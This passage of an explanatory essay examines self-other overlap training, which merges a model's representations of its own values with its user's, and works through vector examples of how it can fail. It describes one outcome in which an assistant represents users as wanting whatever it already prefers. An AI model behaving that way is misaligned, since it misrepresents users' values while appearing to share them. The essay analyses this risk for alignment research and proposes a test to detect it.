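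In the sandwich example, an assistant that shares the user's wish might want to eat a sandwich itself, or it might want her to have one, which is good service or close to it. Pairs like "you want a sandwich" and "Bob wants a sandwich" change both who wants the sandwich and who would get it, so the loss reduces both differences together. A developer could instead pair "Bob wants Bob to have a sandwich" with "you want Bob to have a sandwich". These differ only in who wants it, so training on them would put less pressure on the model to represent different recipients alike.

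### When overlap reaches wants and values

Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending the method to the preferences of the AI and its user, so that the model reasons about its own goals and human values in a more integrated way. This would directly target the separation between what the model knows about human values and its own dispositions. The two-number networks described at the beginning show what complete success could mean.

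In arrangement (a), where each party has its own number, "the user values honesty" is (1, 0) and "I value honesty" is (0, 1). The mean squared error between them is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which falls to zero if both vectors move to their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Reading that the user values honesty then also activates the model's own disposition towards honesty at half strength. In arrangement (b), where the second number marks the owner, the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If both move to their midpoint, (1, 0), they still represent that somebody values honesty, but no longer who.

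In the first outcome, the model comes to be motivated by the values it knows others hold. Some developers would welcome that for honesty or avoiding harm, but the funeral planner should not start to favour burial because one family does. In the second outcome, the planner cannot tell whose wishes it is carrying out. Either outcome would defeat instrumental value knowledge.

The loss is equally low whether the model's representations of itself and the user each move partway or the user's moves all the way to the model's. An assistant trained this way could therefore come to represent its users as wanting whatever it is already disposed to choose. It would then appear to share their values while representing those values less accurately than before. A researcher could detect this by running the test for projection before and after training.
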